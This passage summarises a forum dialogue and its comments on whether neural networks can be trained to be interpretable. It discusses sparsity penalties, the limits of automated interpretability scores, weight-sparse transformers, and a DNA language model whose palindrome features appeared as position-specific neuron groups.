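The arguments about probes assume that people know what they are looking for. *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?* (2025), a forum dialogue about training networks to be understandable, challenges this assumption. It starts from the premise that the world divides naturally into certain concepts, and that a network trained on the world does too. Researchers who choose an architecture or a training objective are guessing at those concepts. If they guess wrong, the network will look disordered to them, even though it is well organized around its own concepts. They then learn only that the guess failed, which gives them almost no help with the next one.

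The post uses sparsity as its example. Its narrator agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, but doesn't agree that this justifies any particular penalty, such as one on the sum of the absolute values of the activations, or that it shows activations are the right thing to make sparse.

Automated scores are open to the same criticism, because the MIS depends on human judgements of similarity and many other scores depend on written descriptions. A unit that responds to something real but unfamiliar may get a low score. Gradient descent on the score would then push the network to replace that unit with one that matches a familiar concept. Human checks would not catch the error, because people would also find the new unit clearer.

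One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers objected in the comments that crude guesses have already helped. SAEs assume only that concepts activate rarely, yet their units seem closer to real concepts than neurons do. Also requiring sparse connections simplified circuits further, which suggests that researchers can improve their guesses step by step. The strongest support for this is that the researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict a mistake the model would make.

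Another commenter proposed judging a constraint by its effect on performance. In this view, a constraint makes a network worse only if it obstructs the concepts the network would otherwise learn, and one that matched those concepts might even improve it. Weight sparsity makes networks 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, which suggests a poor match, although the researcher replied that they had hardly tried to make the method efficient. If a constraint doesn't reduce performance, it may fit the network's concepts, or the network may have learned a way around it, as in the SoLU models.

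The most concrete example in the discussion comes from someone who spent several months making a DNA language model easier to interpret. Many of its neurons matched recognisable concepts. The commenter had hoped to find one neuron each for CRP and FNR, two DNA patterns of 22 base pairs that are palindromes. Instead, the model had groups of neurons, each active at a single position within the palindromes. The most useful tool was a table of similarities between the activations at every pair of positions,

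$$G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j,$$

which showed that similarity often depended mainly on the distance between the positions. The commenter doubts that SAEs or any obvious kind of sparsity would have made this pattern much clearer. This is one person's informal account of one model, but it shows how a network can represent a known concept well in a form that nobody expected.

A probe requires less of a network because it has to find only one property, which someone must already have named. The rest of the network can stay obscure. The commenter also doubts that linear probes are a reliable test of whether a model has a concept, since this model handled CRP well without using a single direction for the whole pattern.
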